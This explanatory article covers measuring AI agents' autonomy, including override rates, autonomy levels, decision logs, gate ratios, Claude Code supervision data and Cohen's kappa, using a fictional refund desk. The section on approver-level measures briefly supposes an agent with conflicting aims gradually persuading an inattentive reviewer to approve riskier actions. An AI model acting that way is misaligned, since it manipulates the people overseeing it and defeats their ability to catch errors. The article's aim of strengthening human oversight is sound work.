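# Measuring the autonomy performance of AI agents: decision accuracy, outcomes and human overrides

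## What counts as a decision, an outcome and an override

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, sending messages or approving a payment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, uses this definition, which suits measurement because an observer can count tool use. No definition is generally accepted. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers have used the word "agent" in different ways since the 1970s, and that both a program that calls one tool and one that pursues a goal over many steps may be called agents.

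Anyone who runs an agent with little supervision needs to know whether its decisions are right, whether they lead to good results, and how often and how well people step in. Two teams can count the same events and get different totals if they define "decision" or "override" differently.

A decision is the agent's choice of what to do in one case, and it takes effect unless a person changes it. Decisions are easy to count at a refund desk, where each request ends in a yes or a no. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) distinguishes case-by-case decisions like these, including insurance reimbursement claims, from continuous control, such as driving. A car adjusts its steering continuously, so anyone counting its decisions has to define what counts as one.

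The choice of unit can greatly change a measure of an agent's autonomy. Anthropic counted single tool calls in its customers' traffic because it could not link their requests into whole sessions. For Claude Code, its own coding agent, it could count turns, each running from when the agent starts work until it stops. Lassiter and Bent list two versions of a "human intervention rate", one per task and one per step. If an agent completes ten tasks of twenty steps each, and a supervisor intervenes once in each of five tasks, the rate is 50% per task and 2.5% per step.

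An outcome is what happens in the world after the decision, such as the customer buying again or disputing the charge with the bank. The outcome doesn't determine whether the decision was correct. An agent that approves a refund on convincing evidence has decided correctly under the shop's policy, even if the evidence later proves to be forged. Scoring correctness therefore requires a separate reference standard, which is the answer that counts as correct. It often comes from an expert, a qualified person who judges the same case for measurement purposes without seeing the agent's answer. A reviewer, by contrast, works inside the live system and can accept, change or stop what the agent has decided. One employee can be both expert and reviewer, but not on the same case, because a reviewer has already seen the agent's answer.

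### Autonomy and the human's role

Capability is how well an agent performs on tests, while autonomy is how far its designers let it act without human involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose the level of autonomy while capability stays fixed. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only call a calculator, but does many sums in the background unsupervised, has low agency and high autonomy.

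Feng and colleagues' scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the human. To hold capability constant, they imagine asking one agent, with the same model and tools at every level, to help someone understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level and human role | How the agent handles the request | Control the human must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The human plans and does the research; the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand | Invocation or approval before the agent acts |
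| 2. Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan; the agent reads the reports while the human keeps the data analysis | Takeover at any point, and a shared view of progress |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks which literature to explore further | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone and returns only for a missing access key or to confirm the report's format | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the human can set |
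| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the human can read its activity log | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues define an agent's level of autonomy by the role of the user, meaning whoever makes the request. At a refund desk, however, the customer makes the request and an employee supervises the agent, so the level there depends on the employee's role.

Real products rarely operate at a single level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents, based on public documentation. It placed ChatGPT Agent, which stops for the user's approval at sensitive steps such as a checkout, between levels 2 and 4. HubSpot's Breeze agents operate at levels 1 to 3 while an employee is configuring them and at level 5 once they run on automatic triggers. Anthropic treats autonomy as a property of a deployment, shaped by the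 model, the user and the product together. For instance, Claude Code asks permission for each action by default, but a user can switch that off. Because different levels need different measures, whoever measures an agent has to record the level at which it actually operates, which may differ from the one its designers intended.

Autonomy and capability are also harder to separate in testing than in theory. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person gives the agent a little more help each round until it passes a chosen accuracy threshold. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. But a more capable agent would need less help and so receive a higher level, regardless of the level its designers intended. The test therefore seems better suited to finding the highest level an agent can sustain at a given accuracy than the level at which a company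 runs it.

### The kinds of override

An override is any human act that replaces, blocks, interrupts or reverses an agent's decision. The earliest kind is rejecting a decision before it is carried out. In the air-traffic example of *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a controller can reject the system's recommendation and rely on personal judgement, or edit the recommendation by adjusting its parameters. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording the joint work of people and agents, describes an edit at a refund desk. The agent drafts a reply and proposes a credit, and the reviewer changes both the wording and the amount. Only the change to the amount is an override, because the new wording doesn't alter the decision.

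Interruption stops an agent that is already at work. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, includes a case in which a user asked for a change to a project's README file and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. In a takeover, the person stops the agent and also assumes control of the task. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) draws this distinction and notes that an agent may be halfway through an action when the person steps in, so designers must decide whether it aborts at once or finishes the step.

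A reversal undoes a decision after the agent has acted on it. Another user in *SWE-chat* undid work that the agent had already committed to the project and demanded a completely different approach. A refund desk reverses a decision when it pays a customer whom the agent had earlier refused. Some acts can't be reversed, such as an email that has reached a customer, although Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible.

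European law will require most of these options for the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of decisions that a human could have overridden. The restriction to those decisions matters because some agents are hard to interrupt. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of their 30 agents, and they report that users of Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, cannot easily step in between sending a request and getting the result. An auditor could not judge Comet's work from a count of zero interruptions, since the interface itself would explain the count.

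Approvals and escalations do not count as overrides. Lassiter and Bent's intervention rate includes manual approvals, so it can be high even for an agent whose proposals were all accepted unchanged. An escalation occurs when the agent chooses to stop and hand a case or a question to a human. If a coding agent pauses to ask which workflow the user prefers, the user's answer is not an override, because the agent had not yet decided. A compulsory approval step is not an escalation, because the agent does not choose to stop.

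Not every override marks an error, either. Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements midway. An override count combines all of these, which is one reason the override rate is misleading on its own.

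### What a decision log must record

Measurement depends on what the system wrote down at the time. The table shows a sufficient record for one invented refund request.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| The case | Request number, date, refund policy in force, agent version, level of autonomy |
| Information available | Order history, the customer's message and two photographs, as they stood at that moment |
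| The agent's answer and confidence | Refuse; 71% confident |
| What the reviewer saw | The answer, a summary and both photographs; 40 seconds on screen |
| What the reviewer did, and why | Overrode the refusal; "damage happened in transit" |
| The result | Refund paid; no further complaint within 60 days |

The record of a case has to preserve the information the agent had when it decided. Otherwise, an expert who scores the case months later would blame the agent for not knowing facts that emerged afterward. The record also has to include the agent's original answer. Shahid and colleagues note that this answer may be lost in present practice because many systems save only the final text after a human edit, which leaves no record of the override. Escalations can also be lost when the log does not distinguish an agent that declined to decide from one that timed out.

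*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a stricter design. Its decision record holds scores from before and after review, with a separate entry for every human edit. For live use, it recommends recording the reviewer's name, the model and prompt versions, and the reason for each intervention in a database where entries can be added but not changed.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) surveys more than 25 ways of logging automated decisions and finds none that combines the context and logic of a decision with indicators of its quality and a record of human overrides. Solozobov proposes a format that does, but evaluates it only through analysis and published benchmarks, not in a working system. To save storage, the format keeps full evidence only for high-stakes decisions. That is reasonable for investigating accidents,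 but it makes measurement difficult because nobody can score a routine approval once its evidence is gone. Measurement therefore also requires full records for a random sample of routine decisions.

*Article 12* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must identify the people who verified a result, but they don't have to include the system's confidence or the reviewer's reasons. An operator who wants to measure overrides has to record the confidence and reasons voluntarily.

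### A refund agent in numbers

A fictional shop's agent decides 10,000 refund requests, and the correct decision under the reference standard is known for each one. The agent refuses 1,000 requests, 300 of them wrongly, and approves 9,000, 200 of them wrongly. It therefore makes 500 wrong decisions, or 5% of the total, but 30% of its refusals are wrong, compared with about 2% of its approvals.

An attentive reviewer can override any of the 10,000 decisions. The reviewer overrides 400 of the 500 wrong ones and 190 of the 9,500 correct ones.

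| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer lets it stand | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent's decision is wrong | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Agent's decision is right | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The override rate is 590 out of 10,000, or 5.9%. Since every request has only two possible answers, an override either corrects a wrong decision or makes a correct one wrong. With partial refunds, a reviewer could also replace one wrong amount with another. The 400 good overrides each remove an error, and the 190 mistaken ones each add one. Together with the 100 errors that the reviewer missed, that leaves 290 wrong decisions, or 2.9% of all requests.

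## Choosing measures for each level of autonomy

The refund desk's override rate of 5.9% came from a reviewer who could override any of the 10,000 decisions. Suppose the shop shows the reviewer only the 1,000 refusals and lets approvals take effect without review. The reviewer still overrides 80% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones, which means 240 of the 300 wrong refusals and 14 of the 700 correct ones. With 254 overrides in 1,000 decisions, the override rate rises to 25.4%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

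The number of wrong decisions has also fallen slightly, from 290 when the reviewer saw everything to 274 now: 60 wrong refusals that the reviewer missed, 14 correct refusals that the reviewer overturned, and 200 wrong approvals that nobody checked. Reviewing the 9,000 approvals had corrected 160 errors but introduced 176, because the reviewer overturned 2% of the correct approvals, which far outnumbered the wrong ones. The comparison assumes that the reviewer is equally good at judging refusals and approvals and that all errors cost the same. A real shop would have to check both assumptions.

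An override rate therefore means little unless readers know the level of autonomy at which it was measured. For each of the five levels, the table lists what to measure and a number that is easy to collect but misleading.

| Level and human role | Quality | Human involvement | Safety | Misleading number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Share of the agent's edits that survive in the finished work | Agent actions per human request | Actions taken without a request or approval | Suggestions accepted at first sight |
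| 2. Collaborator | Share of joint tasks finished to standard | Takeovers per delegated task | Share of takeovers that came before any damage | How often the human agrees with the agent |
| 3. Consultant | Share of finished tasks that need no rework | Plan rejections, and questions whose answers changed the work | Actions outside the agreed plan | Number of questions asked |
| 4. Approver | Share of decisions still wrong after review | Mandatory approvals per consequential decision | Reviewer sensitivity | Approval rate |
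| 5. Observer | Error rate in an audited random sample | Time from an error to its detection | Share of attempted stops that succeed | Number of interventions; length of unattended runs |

### What to count at each level

The choices follow from the controls that the human has. Counting takeovers makes sense only where a person can take over, for example.

At level 1, the operator does the planning and asks the agent for small pieces of help, such as a summary or a few lines of code. The share of edits that survive in the finished work is a better measure than the acceptance rate, because an operator can accept a suggestion with one click and delete it a minute later. However, an edit can also survive because nobody read it closely. The number of actions per request measures how much work each instruction starts. If it keeps growing, the agent may no longer be working at level 1. Since a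 level 1 agent may act only on request or with approval, the safety count should be zero.

A collaborator can take over at any point, for instance when the agent searches for papers in an endless loop or invents references. Taking over takes more effort than making a small edit, so it is a stronger sign of a problem. But some people may take over only to practise a skill, and Feng and colleagues recommend level 2 partly for them. The reasons recorded in the log distinguish these cases. The log should also show whether the agent did any damage before the takeover.

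Agreement between collaborator and agent is a poor substitute for these counts. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured on four analytical decisions and the final recommendation. On the analytical decisions, participants went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

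Both options were defensible and the agent's preference was random, so the high agreement could not reflect better judgement by the agent. Anyone counting objections would have seen few and might have concluded that the experts had independently confirmed the agent's work. The experiment involved one kind of task and a small group, but the participants were trained and were making decisions within their own field.

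A user acting as a consultant gives feedback but may be unable to take control or edit the output directly. If so, there will be no takeovers to count, however badly the agent works. The user influences the work mainly through the plan, so the share of plans the user rejects is a natural measure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission for single actions. A plan lets the user judge a whole approach before any work has gone into it, whereas a permission request usually concerns one routine command. A rejected plan isn't necessarily a bad one, though, because reading it may show users that their own request was unclear.

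Evaluators also need to sort the agent's questions by usefulness, because a raw count rises equally whether the agent spots a real ambiguity or asks for something it could have looked up. A question is useful if its answer changes what the agent does next, which evaluators can check by logging the plan before and after the answer. For safety, the same log should show any action outside the agreed plan.

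At the approver level, the agent works alone and then asks a person to approve the result. Reviewer sensitivity, the share of the agent's wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides, becomes the main safety measure because the reviewer is the last person who can stop an error. At the refund desk, reviewers override 400 of the agent's 500 wrong decisions, so sensitivity is 80%. Measuring it requires a set of decisions known to be wrong, which a company can get from an audit or by planting errors in the queue.

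The approval rate is much easier to collect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put it at 93% of permission prompts in March 2026, and by August Anthropic was reporting 97%. The company interprets this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" without paying close attention, although it acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. The rate alone doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. At the refund desk, the attentive reviewer catches 400 errors and lets 94.1% of decisions stand, which is less than six percentage points below the rate for a reviewer who approves every case without looking and catches none.

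Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an open problem for level 4. They add that an agent whose aims conflict with the user's could exploit it by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. The approval rate would rise as this happened, just as it would if the agent were really improving.

An observer can only read the agent's activity log and switch the agent off in an emergency. Because the observer can't override single decisions, a low override count doesn't measure the agent's performance, and someone has to score a random sample of its decisions instead. Time to detection shows whether anyone reads the log. If a shop's refund agent begins accepting forged photographs on Monday and an employee notices on Thursday, detection takes three days, and the shop pays every forged claim in between. A stop succeeds if it ends all activity before further harm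 occurs. The shop can test this by pressing the switch while refunds are in the queue and counting the payments that still go out.

Safety measures that count what the agent did, regardless of how a person responded, apply at every level of autonomy. Lassiter and Bent describe a risk score that multiplies the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule by the average severity of those violations. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one, and a task with several violations is scored by its most severe. If an agent breaks a rule in 4% of its tasks, always at medium severity, its risk score is 0.02. The scheme uses a language model to identify violations, so that model's errors affect the score. Comparisons across levels must also count violations that a reviewer blocked, because otherwise an agent would look safer merely because someone was checking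 it.

### Assisted evaluation, step by step

The table presupposes that the level is known. Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation offers a way to find out how much help an agent needs before anyone puts it to work. A helper stands by while the agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, and the test proceeds in rounds:

1. The evaluator sets an accuracy threshold, T, and runs the agent without any help. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it counts as level 5.
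2. If it falls short, the helper begins to approve and reject actions, as an approver would. If that isn't enough, the helper gives the fuller feedback of a consultant in the next round, and so on down the scale. The helper records every involvement.
3. When the agent reaches T, the evaluator compares the record with the descriptions of the levels and assigns the one that fits.

The refund agent gets 95% of its decisions right without help, so it fails the first round when T is 97%. The attentive reviewer raises accuracy to 97.1%, so the agent passes the second round and counts as level 4. If T were 95%, the same agent would count as level 5. The level also depends on the helper. If a reviewer caught only half of the 500 errors and still overturned 190 correct decisions, 440 decisions would be wrong. Accuracy would be 95.6%, and the agent would drop to level 3 or lower even though its own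 decisions had not changed. Evaluators should therefore always report the value of T and some measure of the helper's skill alongside a result from this test.

The procedure takes a lot of work, because an agent that ends at level 1 has gone through five rounds. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level where the evaluator expects the agent to be, then giving less help if it passes and more if it fails. The helper can also be another AI agent, which saves labour but makes the result depend on how closely that agent resembles the employees who will fill that role. Each round should use fresh tasks of equal difficulty, because a helper who has already seen a task may remember the answer.

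A cheaper and safer method rates an agent's autonomy from its code, without running it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) develops a rating scheme from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and applies it to a selection of applications. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary step but object that it misses how the user and the agent interact. Inspecting the code can reveal an approval step, for instance, but not whether the agent can reach the required accuracy when the user does nothing beyond approving.

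Tests of this middle ground are rare. Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Measuring Data Science Automation*, surveyed the tools for evaluating AI in data science and found that most test either an assistant that follows a human's steps or an agent that works entirely alone. A few cover the levels in between, including some that pair the agent with a simulated user. Testini and colleagues argue that an evaluation should account for both the quality of the result and the human labour behind it. A benchmark that reports only quality would not distinguish an agent that needed ten corrections from one that needed none.

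### The ratio of mandatory gates to decisions

Five levels are a coarse scale, and two refund desks at level 4 may demand very different amounts of human work. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, propose a continuous measure for agents that do chemistry research:

gate ratio = mandatory human gates ÷ consequential decisions

A mandatory gate is a point at which ordinary work cannot continue until a person acts, such as when a chemist must verify a protocol before the laboratory instruments run it. Monitoring, inspection after the fact, emergency stops and instructions given at the start are not mandatory gates if the agent could continue without them.

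The gate ratio is the share of decisions that require human action. If the shop requires a reviewer to confirm all 10,000 refund decisions, the ratio is 1. If it requires confirmation only for the 1,000 refusals, the ratio is 0.1. If reviewers may step in but don't have to, the ratio is 0, even if they intervene often. The override rate measures what reviewers did when they had the chance to act.

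*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models in agents, distinguishes three common arrangements for human oversight. Approval before an action is always a mandatory gate, while review after an action is one only if the agent has to wait for it before continuing. In the third arrangement, the agent runs until a rule detects a risk, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then halts for a human. Each halt is a gate, so the number of gates depends on the cases that come in. Operators can choose the arrangement separately for each task and tool, so one agent may have several gate ratios.

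A product's default settings may also differ from the settings people use. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The ratio for such a product has to be calculated from logs of real sessions, because calculating it from the default configuration would greatly overstate it.

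The gate ratio counts a careless signature the same as a careful one. It also depends on which decisions count as consequential, so a shop could halve its ratio by counting the wording of each reply as a second decision. Li and colleagues insist on reporting autonomy separately from competence, because an agent may have the authority to run a whole experiment but do it unreliably, while a highly accurate predictor may have no authority at all. At the refund desk, that means reporting the ratio alongside the number of wrong final decisions. Reviewing every decision gives a ratio of 1 with 290 errors, and reviewing only refusals gives 0.1 with 274. Without the error counts, reviewing every decision would look more cautious.

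### How supervision changes with experience

The best evidence on how people supervise agents in practice comes from Anthropic's study of February 2026. It combines complete Claude Code sessions with a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from other customers' traffic, all from late 2025 to early 2026. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the sessions instead of reading them themselves. The classifications covered features such as the complexity of a task, the reason for an interruption and whether a human was involved.

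As users gained experience with Claude Code, they let it run with full automatic approval more often, from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupted it more often, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. These figures come from interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

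Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently from new ones. A new user approves each action in advance and can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have little reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. In terms of the five levels, many experienced users have moved from approving towards watching, so objections that used to appear as refused permissions now appear as interruptions. Approvals alone would therefore suggest that experienced users had stopped supervising, and interruptions alone would suggest that the agent served them worse.

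That account fits both trends, but other factors could contribute. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that the product starts everyone on manual approval, so some people may be adjusting the settings to their taste. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early. Separate interruption rates for automatically and manually approved sessions would help distinguish these causes. The rise from 5% to 9% does not measure the agent's quality, because the two groups had different opportunities to object.

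The customers' traffic showed a related pattern. Claude detected some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The difference may arise because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. The percentages are upper limits, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. For example, a customer's message that an agent is sorting can look like an instruction.

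Among Anthropic's own employees, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. This fall is easier to interpret than the rise among outside users because a measure of quality accompanies it. A drop in employees' attention alone would not explain the doubling in success. However, Claude judged the success, and the success rate covers only the hardest of four classes of task, whereas Anthropic reports interventions only as an average per session. Employees of the company that builds the agent are also not typical users.

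### Running time and the agent's own stops

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code's turns last. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Duration is an unreliable measure of autonomy, although any log contains it. A faster model does the same work in less time, and so does an agent that divides a task among several subagents. For example, Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times as fast, which shortens turns without making the agent any less independent. More ambitious tasks lengthen turns, but a stuck agent can also run for a long time while achieving nothing.

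The longest turns grew steadily longer, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models cannot be the only cause. It suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, possibly because the mix of users and tasks had changed. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and people had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

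Anthropic also argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its internal figures, which show more success and fewer interventions, support this better than its comparison of Claude Code's longest turns with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and the longest turns were far shorter. Anthropic itself warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure describes how long a task takes a human, while turn duration describes how long the agent runs, and an agent may finish five hours of human work in minutes.

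Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask the user. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Its reasons for stopping, drawn from a sample of 500,000 completed turns, can be matched to the level at which it was in effect working. In 35% of the stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it clarified a vague request, which is how an agent treats a user who acts as a consultant. In 12% it lacked a password or other access, and in 11% it wanted confirmation before acting, which is how an agent treats a user who acts as an approver. Another 21% were for gathering diagnostic information or test results. Claude Code was therefore working at two or more levels, and a combined intervention rate would average over them.

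More questions on harder tasks are a promising sign, but the counts don't show that the agent asked at the right moments. Some questions may have been unnecessary, and features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before starting work, may have affected the counts.

The study covers one company's models, and its most detailed findings come from software work, where a user can often check the result by running it. A refund decision can't be checked as quickly, so an experienced refund reviewer might have less reason than an experienced programmer to review the agent's work less closely. In the customer data, sampling by tool call gives long workflows more weight than short ones. Anthropic also could not see whether a customer's employees reviewed the work afterwards, and it could not always tell real actions from tests.

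### Later figures from Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) adds measures that depend less on how users approve actions. It analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

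Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. The average was about eight when users kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude did most of the planning. It also rose with the user's knowledge of the task, from about five for novices to 12 for experts. More actions per instruction can therefore reflect a better-informed user as well as a more independent agent. A model again rated expertise and attributed decisions based on the transcripts. The study also excluded non-interactive use, where agents presumably have the most autonomy.

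The February figures on automatic approval cannot be assumed to hold today, because Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a second model reviews actions in place of the user in this mode. The agent returns to manual approval only if that model blocks it three times in a row or twenty times in a session. Since users no longer have to change a setting to get fewer prompts, as they did in February, a jump in unprompted sessions after August would be weak evidence that people trust the agent more.

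## Comparing the agent's decisions with those of human experts

To find out whether an agent's decisions are right, an evaluator has to compare them with an expert's answers to the same cases. Approvals, interruptions and running times only show how people supervise the agent. The comparison can overstate the agent's accuracy if the expert saw its answer first, or if one answer is so common that almost any two judges would usually agree. It can also understate the agent's accuracy when the expert is wrong.

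### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator first draws cases at random from real traffic, because cases written for a test tend to be clearer than the ones customers send, and so easier for the agent. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) shortened the task descriptions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the attached files to find a figure. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter versions because it struggled to work out the missing context. A refund agent that handles clear test requests well might likewise do worse when a customer forgets to say what was wrong with the goods.

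A random sample contains few cases of the rarer decision. The agent refuses only about 100 of every 1,000 requests the shop receives. The shop can sample extra refusals, provided that it weights the results by the real shares of refusals and approvals. The agent is wrong on 30% of refusals and about 2% of approvals, so in a sample of 500 of each, about 16% of its decisions would be wrong. Weighted by the real shares of 10% and 90%, the error rate is 5%.

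The expert needs the same information the agent had. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, explains why this is hard to arrange. A tool that predicts reoffending works from recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. A judge has those facts but may also notice remorse or a gang tattoo, and may be swayed by fatigue or the defendant's manner. When judge and tool disagree, the cause may be different information or different judgement, and an evaluator can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

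At the refund desk, the decision log solves most of this problem because it preserves the information the agent had. An expert who sees only that information faces the same decision as the agent. To decide how to run the desk, the shop may also want to know whether the agent does as well as an employee who can phone the customer. That requires a separate comparison under ordinary working conditions, and if the agent does worse there, the only reason might be that it can't phone customers.

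Several experts should judge each case separately before they discuss it. The evaluator also needs a written rule for combining their answers into one reference standard, such as taking the majority answer of three experts, or using a senior colleague's decision when two experts differ. The rule has to be set before anyone scores the agent, because otherwise the evaluator could try several rules and keep the one that gives the agent the best score.

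A majority vote can be considerably more reliable than the individual experts. If three experts each decide 90% of cases correctly, and their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are right in 97.2% of cases. Independence is a strong assumption, though. If all three learned the same wrong reading of the refund policy, they will make the same mistakes, and the majority will be wrong too.

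Finally, the evaluator grades each error by severity, without knowing who made it. Suppose the agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, ten of them serious, and an employee makes 70, two of them serious. Which one ranks higher depends on the weights. If a serious error counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25, the agent scores 20 and the employee 19, so the employee does slightly better despite making more errors. The evaluator has to fix the weights in advance, like the rule for disagreements, and the report should give the number of errors in each class so that readers can apply their own weights.

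Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to review tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human professional and rate how serious the model's failures were. Roughly 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category that covers harm such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". Counting only losses would have given a slightly weaker slide deck the same weight as a dangerous recommendation.

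### Why a reviewer's acceptance overstates agreement

The attentive reviewer at the refund desk lets 94.1% of the agent's decisions stand. The reviewer saw the agent's answer before judging each case, so this figure does not measure how often a human expert would independently reach the same decision.

Suppose that an expert working alone would disagree with the agent on 14% of requests. If the same expert sees the agent's answer first and accepts it in half of those cases, measured agreement rises from 86% to 93%, although the agent's decisions have not changed. The size of this effect will vary with the work, but an agent's preference can sway even specialists, as it did in the experiment by Herdağdelen and colleagues.

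A reviewer also has an easier task than an expert, because the reviewer only has to judge whether the agent's decision is acceptable, while the expert has to work out what the decision should be. If the agent offers a partial refund of $30, a reviewer who would have paid $40 may well approve it. If an expert decides the same case without seeing the offer and writes down $40, the data will include the $10 difference.

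A shop that has only its review log should therefore call the 94.1% an acceptance rate. To measure how often the agent's decisions match those of the same staff, it can hide the agent's answer on a random sample of requests until the employee has recorded a decision.

The two figures measure different things, and a shop may need both. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool may predict better than judges on its own yet fail to improve their decisions, for instance because they routinely disregard its advice. A blind comparison tests the agent's judgement alone, so it doesn't predict what the agent and a reviewer will decide together.

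### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the agent and the expert give the same answer. It can be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the others. If an expert approves 90% of refund requests, a program that approves every request will agree with that expert 90% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that accuracy can mislead in the same way, since a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time if fewer than 5% of the people arrested reoffend.

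Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept their own approval rate but distributed the approvals at random:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table applies the formula to two more invented shops, where an agent and an expert each judge the same 1,000 requests.

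| | Few refusals | Even split |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both approve | 850 | 450 |
| Agent approves, expert refuses | 50 | 50 |
| Agent refuses, expert approves | 50 | 50 |
| Both refuse | 50 | 450 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

At the shop with few refusals, the agent and the expert each approve 90% of requests. By chance, they would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of requests and both refuse 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Their observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. At the shop with an even split, observed agreement is also 90%, but chance agreement is 25% + 25% = 50%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

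The lower kappa reflects a real weakness that raw agreement does not show. Where refusals are few, the agent refuses only 50 of the 100 requests that the expert refuses, compared with 450 of 500 for the agent in the evenly split case. The program that approves everything has the lowest kappa, 0, because its chance agreement is 90%, the same as its actual agreement.

But kappa has the opposite fault when one answer is very rare, because it then falls even if the judges are as skilled as before. Suppose two judges each decide 95% of cases correctly, whether the right answer is to approve or to refuse, and their errors are independent. They agree on 90.5% of cases whatever the mix. If half of the requests deserve refusal, their kappa is 0.81, but if only 1% do, it is 0.14. Most of their refusals in the second setting are mistakes, because so many of the requests are good. The low kappa reflects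 this, but it doesn't show that these judges are less competent than the ones who scored 0.81.

For the same reason, kappas from two samples with different shares of refusals are not comparable, and a fixed threshold such as 0.6 is not a sound way to judge an agent. The four counts are more useful than any single coefficient because a reader can use them to work out raw agreement, kappa and the agent's record on each kind of case.

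### When experts disagree

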